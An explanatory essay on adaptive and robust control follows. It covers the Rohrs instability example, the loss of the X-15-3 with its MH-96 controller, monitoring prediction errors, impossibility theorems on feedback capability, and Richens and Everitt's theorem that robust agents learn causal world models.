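By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which describes how quickly its response fades at high frequencies, and an upper limit on its order. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can happen when a physical plant violates that assumption.

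The controller in their main example assumes a plant with the response 2/(s+1), where s is the variable engineers use to describe behaviour over time. Left alone, an error in this plant shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The true plant has an additional factor:

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

With the assumed plant, the loop stays stable however high the feedback gain, but the omitted part makes the true loop unstable at a gain of about 17. Many designers would consider that part harmless because it is well damped and settles about fifteen times as fast as the rest.

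The controller starts with a gain of 0.65, well within the stable range. It then adjusts itself so that the plant's output follows that of a reference model, which defines the desired response. The table shows the results of five simulations.

| Command (target signal) | Disturbance in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
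| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | The same, after a longer time |

Two mechanisms explain these results. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose a swing reinforces it. If a signal at this frequency persists, the adaptive part of the controller responds to it more and more strongly, until each swing is larger than the last.

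The other mechanism works at any frequency. The controller changes its feedback gain at a rate equal to the measured output times the output's deviation from the reference model. If a disturbance appears in both, their product has a nonzero average and the gain drifts. When the command is zero, the output and its deviation are equal, so the gain grows with the running total of the squared deviation, as k does in Nussbaum's method.

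The last simulation in the table shows that this drift can be misleading, because the loop performs better as it approaches instability. With a feedback gain of K, a constant disturbance of 3 leaves an error of 3/(1 + 2K). The error is 1.3 at the initial gain and falls below 0.1 as the gain approaches 17. By this arithmetic, performance improves for roughly 800 seconds before the loop becomes unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the loop's output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

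An earlier draft by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), under the same title, concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The published version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as the literature then described them, applied to plants with unmodelled dynamics. It recommends keeping a known stable controller in reserve.

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström attributed the problem to the commands. A constant command provides enough excitation to determine only one number, but the controller was adjusting two. The two could drift along a curve of values that fitted the data equally well, as the estimates of the heater and the draught could. A slowly varying command, if large enough, would determine both numbers without exciting the omitted dynamics. To avoid fitting a model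 to bad data, Åström suggested that engineers who can't choose the command monitor the excitation and, when it is too weak, add test signals or switch adaptation off.

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation can help, but warned that the loop may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors or disturbances. The excitation also has to be at the right frequencies, since the sine wave at 16.1 radians per second provides plenty of it and causes the failure. Filtering the output error only lowers the frequency at which a command destabilizes the loop.

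The IEEE Control Systems Society's history of adaptive control (2021) lists modifications developed to counteract these instabilities. One common modification stops the updates when the error is small enough to be noise. Another keeps the estimates within limits set in advance. In the draughty room, a lower limit of 0.5 on the heater's estimated strength would hold the gain at 1 or below, and the error would settle at one degree. Setting that limit requires prior knowledge of the heater, so the designer is relying on a bounded set of plants, as in robust control.

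An engineer cannot determine from bounded estimates alone how much unmodelled dynamics a loop can tolerate. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, finding practically meaningful stability margins remained an open problem long after the early 1980s. The thesis offers a solution for a class of linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, also requires full state measurement, and limits the estimates so that the loop behaves like a linear system whenever an estimate reaches its limit.

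### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Of the three aircraft built, only X-15-3 had an adaptive flight controller, the MH-96. As the aircraft climbed, the air became too thin for its control surfaces to have much effect, and small rockets took over. On the way down, the surfaces regained their effect within seconds. Because their effect varied so much, no single controller gain suited the whole flight.

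NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 controller on X-15-3 raised its gain until the loop was about to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It did not estimate the aircraft's properties or need accurate prior knowledge of the aerodynamics, yet the aircraft responded nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA considered X-15-3 superior to the two aircraft with fixed gains.

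The method depended on detecting the oscillation. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and mask the signals that the gain changer monitored, causing the gain to rise when it should have fallen. During re-entry, looseness in the mechanical linkages also delayed the necessary drop in gain. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a saturated pitch command could leave no tail movement available for roll. On two flights before the accident, this saturation had briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

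On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The aircraft's right wingtip pod carried an experiment with a motor-driven probe. NASA (2015) reports that the experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble and that its designers assumed it would be safe everywhere. They didn't know that the commercial motor contained a high-voltage component that would produce electric arcs in thin air.

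Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, time the events to the second. A B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. He then switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he exceeded the planned angles, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right.

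At 10:32:28 Adams reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. The flight controller on the ground told him more than once he was in good shape, including after the aircraft passed its peak altitude of about 261,000 feet. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets with his left hand. The procedure required him to switch off the MH-96, but he did not. His inputs suggest that he was reading the display as if it were in its normal mode, and he did not correct the yaw. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

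After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up. The acceleration incapacitated Adams, who died in the break-up or on impact.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much of this was due to the adaptive controller. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and a reconstructed MH-96, working out the order of events from the radio transcript. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its planned path near the peak, spun, and went into a limit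 cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault. It adds adaptation to a good conventional controller, measures more of the aircraft's motion, limits its own estimates and accounts for saturation. The designer must still know the sign of each control's effect. They concluded that the MH-96's gains had been inadequate for the changed aircraft, and claimed that modern controllers would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. A later version of the work, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), describes the analysis as examining "how and what if" scenarios.

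NASA's reassessment attributes less of the accident to the controller. The agency commissioned it partly to settle lingering questions about how the aircraft's systems failed (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*). Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident, that Adams had no reliable control while it lasted, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable had ground control aborted it when clear signs of malfunction appeared. But they hold the MH-96's limit cycle responsible for the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

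The two accounts therefore agree that the MH-96 prevented recovery from the dive, but differ on why the aircraft entered it. NASA's explanation of the earlier stages is stronger, because it draws on flight data and covers the instruments, the pilot and the ground crew. The simulation includes the engine, tail surfaces and rudder, but omits the small rockets that the real aircraft depended on at high altitude. It also replaces an intermittent fault that affected many systems with a permanent weakness in one surface. The results are good evidence that a modern controller can handle such a weakness, but they don't show that it would have saved Adams, whose display and warning systems had also failed him.

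NASA chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. NASA describes a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive addition that raises the response when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when undesirable frequencies appear. Engineers designed the system to keep direct ties to the classical stability margins, and tested it in 2013 on more than 100 trajectories flown by an F/A-18 jet.

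### Monitoring prediction errors

An engineer can also use the model to detect trouble without letting the controller correct itself. At each step, a monitor predicts the next measurement from the current one and the input, then subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement. If the model is right, the differences should be small and show no pattern.

For the thermostat with k = 0.5 and an initial reading of −4, the model predicts a next reading of −2. The table shows the results of this test for the six errors from the beginning.

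| What the model has wrong | First three prediction errors |
|---|---|
| Weak radiator | −1, −0.75, −0.56 |
| Reversed heat pump | −4, −6, −9 |
| Heat three steps late | −2, −2, −2 |
| Draught | −1, −1, −1 |
| Fumes | 0, 0, 0 |
| Moved thermometer | −2, −2, −2 |

The first prediction error is not enough to tell the weak radiator from the draught, but the pattern of errors soon is. The weak radiator's errors shrink as the input falls, while the draught's stay constant. The late heat and the moved thermometer look the same for three steps, until the heat starts to arrive. If the reading is still stuck then, the thermometer may have been moved or the heater disconnected, and the engineer has to go and look.

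The monitor never detects the fumes, because the model's predictions about temperature are all correct.

Feedback can hide other errors. As long as the thermostat keeps the rule u = −0.5x, a monitor using the earlier model in which the heater cools the room never gives a warning. Even a monitor with the right model would miss a change in the plant if a and b changed but a − 0.5b stayed at 0.5.

Slow changes in a sensor are hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the thermometer's reading drifts upwards by 0.01 degrees per step. If the monitor raises an alarm when the average prediction error reaches three standard errors, it will take about 900 steps to do so. By then the thermometer reads nine degrees too high, and the controller has made the room about nine degrees too cold. If the drift were half as fast, the error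 would be twice as large by the time the alarm went off.

Adaptation can make monitoring less reliable, because each update moves the model towards the data. In the draughty room, the prediction error falls from 1 degree to about 0.2 as the controller's gain reaches the stability limit. A monitor that checks only the latest model would report an improvement. The engineer should also compare the readings with a model that does not adapt, and set an alarm for estimates outside their plausible range.

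An independent measurement can expose faults that a prediction based on the system's own sensors would miss, but someone has to act on the warning. On the X-15-3 flight, a ground controller noticed that the altitude and speed the aircraft transmitted differed from the radar data. According to Barshi and colleagues, the discrepancy began at 10:31:07, almost three minutes before the pilot, Adams, reported the spin.

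## Finding out whether any controller could succeed

No fixed gain could handle both plants when the sign of the input's effect was unknown, but a controller that tested the input first could. The failure of one family of controllers therefore doesn't show that every controller would fail. An impossibility theorem covers every rule that turns the observations so far into an input, including rules that run experiments, change over time or haven't been invented yet.

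These theorems usually show that every rule fails on some plant in the set, though the plant may differ from rule to rule. In most of the cases below, a designer who knew the plant could remove the whole error in one step, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the plant. Bode's integral, by contrast, limits linear controllers even when their model is exact.

### A plant with an unknown response

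Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied the plant

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The controller reads x and sets u. The disturbance w stays within a limit that isn't given to the controller. The function f, which describes the plant's own behaviour, could be almost anything.

Some restriction on f is necessary, and Xie and Guo restrict how steeply it can vary. Their measure is

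L = limit, as α grows, of the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α)

where the largest value is over all pairs of points x and y. In effect, L is the steepest slope of f over long distances. For any slope slightly greater than L, there is a constant c such that f(x) and f(y) differ by at most that slope times |x − y|, plus c. A sudden jump in f adds to c but not to L. A straight line has an L equal to the size of its slope, and a function that stays within fixed limits has an L of zero.

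The theorem gives an exact threshold of 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914. If L is below the threshold, a single rule keeps the readings and inputs bounded for every such f, every starting point and every bounded disturbance. If the set includes all functions with L up to the threshold or higher, then for every rule and every starting point, some f in the set makes the readings grow without limit.

### The rule that reaches the threshold

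After each step, the controller subtracts its own input from the new reading. This leaves the plant's response, f(x) plus a disturbance, which the controller stores with the reading x that produced it. To choose the next input, it finds the stored reading nearest to the present one and predicts the same response. It then sets the input so that, if the prediction is right, the next reading will fall midway between the lowest and highest readings so far.

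Aiming for the midpoint is cautious. Predictions are good near old readings and poor far from them, and the midpoint is meant to keep new readings among the old ones. Once a stored reading is close enough to the present one, the controller aims for the target value instead. This method doesn't require knowing L, c or the size of the disturbances.

Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, works through a plant that shows where the threshold comes from. Let f(x) = Lx + 1, with no disturbances, and let the first reading and the first input both be zero. The next reading is 1. As long as the readings keep rising, the nearest stored reading is the previous one, and the middle of the range is x(t)/2. The input is therefore

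u(t) = −(L x(t−1) + 1) + x(t)/2

and the plant follows

x(t+1) = (L + 1/2) x(t) − L x(t−1)

| L | Readings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.625, 5.5625 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.875, 48.8125 |

With L = 2, the readings turn back at the fifth step. The present reading is then 0.0625 from a stored one, so the controller can predict well. If the target is zero and anything within 0.2 counts as close, the next four readings are −0.125, −0.25, −0.25 and 0. With L = 3, the gaps between readings keep widening and the predictions get worse.

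Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − (L + 1/2)z + L = 0. The readings turn back if the solutions are complex, which happens when (L + 1/2)² < 4L. For plants with L above 1, this holds exactly when L is below 3/2 + √2.

### Why no other rule does better

The run with L = 3 illustrates the threshold but proves nothing about other rules. A controller that guessed f was a straight line would learn from the first two responses that f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 4. It could then cancel the plant's behaviour completely, but it would fail on plants where f is not a straight line.

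Xie and Guo prove impossibility by taking an arbitrary control rule and constructing a plant on which it fails. Suppose the readings so far cover a range of width B, and the newest lies a distance d beyond the old edge. The slope limit allows f at the new point to take any value within Ld of its value at the old edge. The next reading can therefore fall anywhere in an interval of width 2Ld, which the input can move but cannot shrink. If the controller centres this interval on the middle of the range, the next reading can land Ld from the middle, which widens the range by Ld − B/2. Any other input puts one end of the interval further from the middle.

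At every step, Xie and Guo pick a far end of the range. The width of the range then grows at least as fast as the equation for the test plant describes, and above the threshold it never stops growing. Finally, they join the chosen values with straight lines to form a single function with slopes no steeper than L, which could have been the real plant from the start.

The theorem is about the worst plant in the set for each rule, so it can't be used to estimate how often a given controller would fail in practice. It also depends on f staying steep however far the readings go. If a real plant's response levels off, its L is zero, so some rule keeps its readings bounded, though possibly at values that would destroy the equipment.

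Prior knowledge raises the threshold. Xie and Guo consider functions for which knowing f(x) also gives f(−x). Each reading then gives information about two points, and the controller can aim for zero instead of the midpoint. In the worst case, the size of the readings follows x(t+1) = L(x(t) − x(t−1)), which eventually stops growing if L is below 4.

### Plants that grow faster than a straight line

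A limit of 4 also appears in a problem where the designer knows much more. The plant is

y(t+1) = θ y(t)ᵇ + u(t) + w(t+1)

and the designer knows everything except the coefficient θ and the noise w. Guo reports that if θ and the noise both follow bell-shaped distributions, some feedback rule stabilizes the plant exactly when the exponent b is below 4. For b of 4 or more, every rule has a positive probability of letting the output grow faster than exponentially.

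Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, found the same limit when the noise never exceeds a known bound and θ lies in a known interval. Their stabilizing rule estimates θ from the largest earlier output, where the noise matters least. If that output was Y and the noise is at most 1, the estimate is wrong by at most 1/Yᵇ. Using this estimate to cancel θyᵇ at the present output y leaves an error of up to (y/Y)ᵇ.

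Suppose two successive outputs are 10 and 1,000. The table lists the largest error this rule can leave at each later step, ignoring the small direct contribution of new noise.

| Exponent b | Largest later outputs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶, 10⁹, 10⁹, 1 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰, 10³⁵, 10¹²⁵ |

The logarithm of each output is b times the difference between the logarithms of the previous two. This is the same equation as in the symmetric case above, with b in place of L, so it has the same limit of 4.

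The limit on what a controller can achieve here depends on noise. Without noise, the first step gives y(1) = θ y(0)ᵇ + u(0), so the controller can solve for θ exactly and then cancel the nonlinear term for any b. For this reason, Li and Xie criticize earlier designs that relied on noise-free models. With noise, the estimate is never exact. In the run with b = 5, learning looks very successful from the estimates alone, because the error in θ shrinks from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵ and then to 10⁻⁵⁰, but the plant magnifies the error faster than it shrinks.

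The Xie–Guo threshold needs no noise at all, because no finite number of readings determines a completely unknown function.

With more unknown coefficients, the limit on growth becomes stricter. For a sum of p power terms with known exponents b₁ > b₂ > … > bₚ and unknown coefficients, Guo gives the polynomial

P(z) = zᵖ⁺¹ − b₁zᵖ + (b₁ − b₂)zᵖ⁻¹ + … + (bₚ₋₁ − bₚ)z + bₚ

If P(z) is negative anywhere between 1 and b₁, no feedback rule stabilizes the plant. With one term, P(z) is z² − bz + b, which again gives the limit of 4. With enough terms, stabilization can be impossible even when the largest exponent is barely above 1. This is why Xie and Guo's study of a completely unknown f assumes that f grows no faster than in proportion to x.

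The designer may also not know the exponent. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, Liu (2026) finds that the limit then falls from 4 to 3√3/2 (about 2.598), even if the designer knows the exponent to within an arbitrarily small interval. But the limit stays at 4 if the exponent is one of a known finite list, however close together the candidates are. When the exponent can lie anywhere in an interval, a slightly larger coefficient can offset a slightly smaller exponent at any one output, so two plants can match at that output and then differ at larger ones.

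These limits assume growth is steep at every large output. *Stabilizability Theorems on Discrete-time Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2020) proves that feedback can stabilize some plants that grow exponentially, provided they also have regions of moderate growth, though these regions can be very sparse.

### Slow readings and unpredictable switching

Li and Xie point out that in continuous time, a controller can stabilize the one-coefficient plant however fast it grows, by pushing back with a still higher power of the output. The limit of 4 arises because a controller that acts in steps cannot react to what happens between steps.

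Guo reports a more direct limit on how far apart readings can be. The plant is dx/dt = f(x) + u, and the controller reads x once every h units of time and holds the input constant in between. The function f is unknown, but |f(x)| never exceeds L|x| + c. If Lh is below log 4 (about 1.39), a single rule can stabilize every such plant. If Lh is above 7.53, every rule fails on at least one of them. Ren and Guo (2005), in *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems*, lowered the 7.53 threshold to about 4.757.

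For example, suppose an uncorrected error can grow at a rate of up to 10 percent a minute. Readings every 13 minutes are frequent enough for a controller to succeed, but readings every 48 minutes are too infrequent for any controller to succeed. More generally, a controller can cope if the error can grow to slightly less than 4 times its size between readings, but not if it can grow to more than about 116 times its size. These results leave the cases in between undecided.

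A plant can also change while the controller is learning about it. Suppose

x(t+1) = A(t) x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where A(t) is always one of two known numbers, A₁ or A₂, and switches from one to the other with a known probability p at each step. The controller can't see which number applies. Guo's condition for keeping the average squared error bounded is

(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

Even a controller that identifies the last value of A perfectly has to predict the next one. Its best input cancels the expected value of A(t)x(t). On average, the remaining squared error is x(t)² times the left side of the condition, so errors build up if the left side is 1 or more.

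If A is 0.5 or 3.5, the left side is 9p(1 − p). With a switching probability of 10 percent, it is 0.81 and feedback works. At 20 percent, it is 1.44 and no control rule works. At 90 percent, it is also 0.81, because a plant that nearly always switches is as predictable as one that rarely does. If the two values of A differ by less than 2, feedback works at any switching probability. More data about the past would not change these results, because the only unknown is whether A will switch next.

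### Many variables and few memories

The midpoint rule relies on the readings lying along a line, where a new reading either falls between old ones or extends the range at one end. With several variables, a new reading can be far from all the old ones in many directions. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026), another preprint, studies the Xie–Guo plant with d variables, each with its own input, where every variable may affect every other. Liu describes the problem as a game in which the controller picks inputs and an opponent picks the plant's responses, subject to the slope limit. One side always has a winning strategy, which implies an exact threshold for each d.

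| Number of variables | Threshold for L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 |
| 2 | Between 1.4 and 2.914 |
| 100 | Above 1 and below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | Above 1 and below 1.01975 |

For large d, the threshold is close to 1 + (log d)/(2d). A plant with L below 1 needs no controller, because its own behaviour pulls distant states back. If there are 100 variables and only the steepness of f is known, feedback therefore extends the range of manageable slopes by less than 15 percent. Liu's explicit rule, based on the nearest reading, works with two variables up to a slope of 1.4. The proof that some rule works all the way to the threshold uses an abstract strategy for the game and doesn't provide a practical controller.

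Knowing how the variables connect can prevent this decline. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, studied networks with known link strengths in which every node has its own input and the same unknown f. The general threshold is 2.914 divided by the largest total strength of the links into any one node. If each node receives three links of strength 1, the threshold is 0.97, whether the network has ten nodes or a thousand. The limit can apply to the network as a whole because links can make it unstable even if each node would be stable alone.

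Memory is a much weaker constraint. The original midpoint rule stores every past reading, so its memory and search time keep growing. An earlier remedy divides the range into small intervals and keeps one record for each, but Yao shows that the number of records needed grows without limit as L approaches the threshold. In a 2026 preprint, Yao proves that six records and five other stored numbers are enough for every L below 2.914.

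The method sets a resolution R to the range's largest one-step growth so far or a sixth of the range, whichever is larger. It deletes a record if its two neighbours are no more than 2R apart. At most six records remain, because seven would span more than 6R, and 6R is at least the whole range. The present reading is still always within R of a remaining record. In the original rule's worst case, the nearest record was already as far away as the range's latest growth, so the deleted records would not have helped.

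Yao also simulated a voltage converter under a fluctuating load. The method kept between two and six records, and its largest voltage error was comparable to that of two conventional controllers. The interval method with a resolution of 0.01 volts kept between 171 and 190 records. Yao leaves open whether fewer than six records would be enough, and which other sets of plants a controller with limited memory can handle.

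### What the theorems grant the controller

In the Xie–Guo plant, f is almost entirely unknown, but one unit of input is known to raise the next reading by exactly one unit in every state. The input can be arbitrarily large, and the controller reads x without error. Subtracting the input from the new reading therefore gives the plant's response with no confounding, however the controller chose that input. The thermostat's records did not allow this separation, because different combinations of the unknown a and b could fit them.

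Xie and Guo chose this structure so that a weak connection between input and plant would not hide the limits that come from uncertainty. If no rule can control every plant in a set, no rule can control every plant in a larger set that contains it, so their impossibility result still holds when plants with less convenient inputs are added. Their guarantee below 2.914 does not carry over in this way, so a designer who isn't sure what the input does cannot rely on it.

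The preprint *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) replaces u by gu in the power-growth plant, where g is fixed and nonzero but unknown. With one power term, this lowers the limit on the exponent from 4 to 3, a figure that Liu credits to earlier work by Li and Guo on bounded parameters and noise. A plant with an exponent of 3.5 is therefore controllable if the designer knows the input's effect, but no rule can control it if that effect has to be learned during operation.

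Below the new limit, Liu's controller learns by sending a series of test pulses, each much larger than the last, and after each pulse it cancels the nonlinear term for a long stretch. Each stretch is twice as long as the one before, so the pulses' contribution to the average squared output shrinks to zero, and the average falls to the lowest value that the noise allows. This proves that such a rule exists, but nobody could build the controller, because the formulas imply that even the first pulse exceeds 10¹³⁹ units.

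A controller can learn the sign of g only because g stays fixed. Suppose instead that x(t+1) = a x(t) + s(t) u(t), where s(t) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently at each step. The expected value of x(t+1)² is a²x(t)² + u(t)². Any nonzero input makes this larger, so the best rule is to do nothing. If a is above 1, the average squared error grows under every rule.

Leaving a variable or a delay out of the model causes a different problem. In the Xie–Guo plant, the same reading always leads to the same response, apart from a bounded disturbance w. In a real room, the response also depends on how warm the walls are, so a stored response may mislead the controller. The guarantee still holds if the hidden variable's influence is bounded, because that influence counts as part of w. Otherwise, the designer has to include the past explicitly in the model.

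Guo gives a limit for plants whose next reading depends in an unknown way on the last p readings. No rule stabilizes all of them if

L + 1/2 ≥ (1 + 1/p)(pL)^(1/(p+1))

For p = 1, this gives the known limit of 2.914. For p = 2, the limit is about 1.80, so a plant with one extra step of memory becomes impossible to control at a much gentler slope. Guo's survey left open whether feedback always succeeds below this limit when p is greater than 1.

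### Variables that the input cannot reach

All these plants have an input that acts on every variable the controller must keep bounded. If no chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from the input to a variable, no rule can change it. Suppose a neighbouring server room has z degrees of excess heat, which grows by 10 percent at each step, and the controller's cooling unit doesn't reach that room:

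z(t+1) = 1.1 z(t)

Since u does not appear in this equation, z follows the same path under every rule. A controller that measures z and learns the figure of 1.1 exactly can forecast the heat but cannot reduce it. If the figure were 0.9, the excess would disappear on its own. The engineer can therefore use the learned figure to determine whether the plant needs another cooling unit.

The measured room may look well controlled in the meantime. Suppose the heat leaks in, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + z(t). A controller given z can hold x at zero by setting u = −x − z. If z starts at 1 and the cooling unit can supply at most 100 units, the room stays on target until step 49, when the required cooling reaches 107 units.

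An input can also reach each variable separately and still be unable to control them together. Suppose one heater warms two rooms, the second half as much as the first:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 0.5 u(t)

The input cancels out of x₁ − 2x₂, so this quantity never changes. If the first room starts four degrees too cold and the second is on target, bringing the first to its target makes the second two degrees too warm. The graph has an arrow from the heater to each room, but it doesn't show this conflict, which depends on the numerical values.

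If the rooms lose heat at different rates, a controller that knows those rates can bring both errors to zero in two steps, by timing one burst of heating or cooling to offset the effects of another. It still cannot hold both rooms on target against two independent steady draughts, because one constant input cannot match two unrelated losses. Holding both on target requires a second heater, or a vent that changes how the first heater's output is divided between the rooms.

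## What a controller must know to cope with many tasks and changes

A thermostat performs its single task using a rule with almost no description of the room, and the good regulator theorem gives no reason to expect the rule to contain more. Designers of learned agents want one system that can pursue many goals or keep working after its surroundings change. Since 2024, researchers have proved that such a system's behaviour determines a model of its surroundings. In this field, the controller is called an agent, the plant its environment, and the rule for choosing actions a policy.

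### Changes in the environment as interventions

A distribution shift occurs when the process generating the data changes between training and use. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a line of research that treats such shifts as interventions on a causal model. An intervention changes only a few mechanisms, so an agent with the right causal model should have little to relearn.

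Suppose a water pipe runs through a loft. When the loft hatch is shut, warm air from the house can't reach the pipe, and it freezes on 70 percent of winter nights. When the hatch is open, it freezes on 10 percent. The residents shut the hatch on half of all nights, so the pipe freezes on 40 percent of nights. The same records also fit a second model, in which freezing affects the hatch instead. In this model, the pipe freezes on 40 percent of nights for reasons unrelated to the hatch, and someone then shuts the hatch with a probability of 87.5 percent if the pipe is frozen and 25 percent if it isn't.

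If the residents begin to shut the hatch on 90 percent of nights, only one number changes in the correct model, while all three change in the reversed model, to 64, 98 and 75 percent. Le Priol and colleagues found that the causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause, as it is here.

### Reading a model from an agent's decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether an agent needs a causal model to cope with such shifts. They judge an agent by its regret, the expected score of the best possible policy minus the expected score of the agent's policy. If the best policy earns 0.7 points a night on average and the agent earns 0.6, its regret is 0.1.

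Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that knows which intervention has taken place and must choose well without practising in the changed environment. If its regret is zero under every intervention in a large set, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small, the decisions are enough to work out an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

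The set contains every "local" intervention, meaning one that changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on other variables. Examples are setting a variable to a constant value and swapping its "on" and "off" values. The set also contains every random mixture of these interventions.

The proof depends on finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent bets each evening on whether the pipe will freeze, and earns one point if it is right. An observer who knows nothing about lofts announces that they will shut the hatch with probability q, and otherwise heat the pipe directly so that it can't freeze. If the pipe freezes with probability 0.7 when the hatch is shut, a bet on freezing wins with probability 0.7q and a bet against it wins with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal when q is 5/7. The observer can vary q to find the value at which the agent's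 bet switches, then calculate the chance of freezing with the hatch shut as 0.5/q, which is 0.7.

With the hatch open, the agent bets that the pipe won't freeze, so the observer uses a lottery between opening the hatch and freezing the pipe directly. The agent now switches its bet at q = 5/9, which implies a 90 percent chance that the pipe stays clear when the hatch is open. Since the risk of freezing is 70 percent with the hatch shut and 10 percent with it open, the hatch must affect the pipe. A third lottery, which sometimes leaves everything alone, gives the overall risk of 40 percent. From this the observer can work out that the residents shut the hatch on half of all nights, although neither the observer nor the agent has looked at it. The probabilities follow an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

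In larger environments, the observer applies the process first to the direct causes of the score, then to the causes of those causes, and so on. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition for the whole theorem: an agent that can protect its score against every disturbance to any of its causes must take account of all of them.

The more regret an agent may have, the less precisely an observer can infer the risk from its switching point. With regret of up to 0.05, the agent may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate of the 70 percent risk could be anything from 67 to 74 percent. With regret of up to 0.1, the estimate could be anything from 64 to 78 percent. If shutting the hatch raised the risk only from 68 to 70 percent, the observer would probably miss the causal arrow representing that effect.

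The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment. If one decision were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything. Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the score varies but never its average. The agent's decisions don't depend on such a variable, so they can't reveal it.

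Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They varied the agents' regret and compared the recovered graphs and probabilities with the true ones, using random guesses as a baseline. The simulations show that an observer can learn a model from imperfect agents. But two variables allow only three graphs, so the test is weak evidence about environments of realistic size.

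Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To assess these patients without first experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. An AI system doing the same job would need to know this too.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The 2024 proof assumes that the decision affects the score only directly. Betting on the pipe meets this condition, but heating it does not, because heating changes the score by changing the pipe. The assumption therefore excludes ordinary feedback control. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

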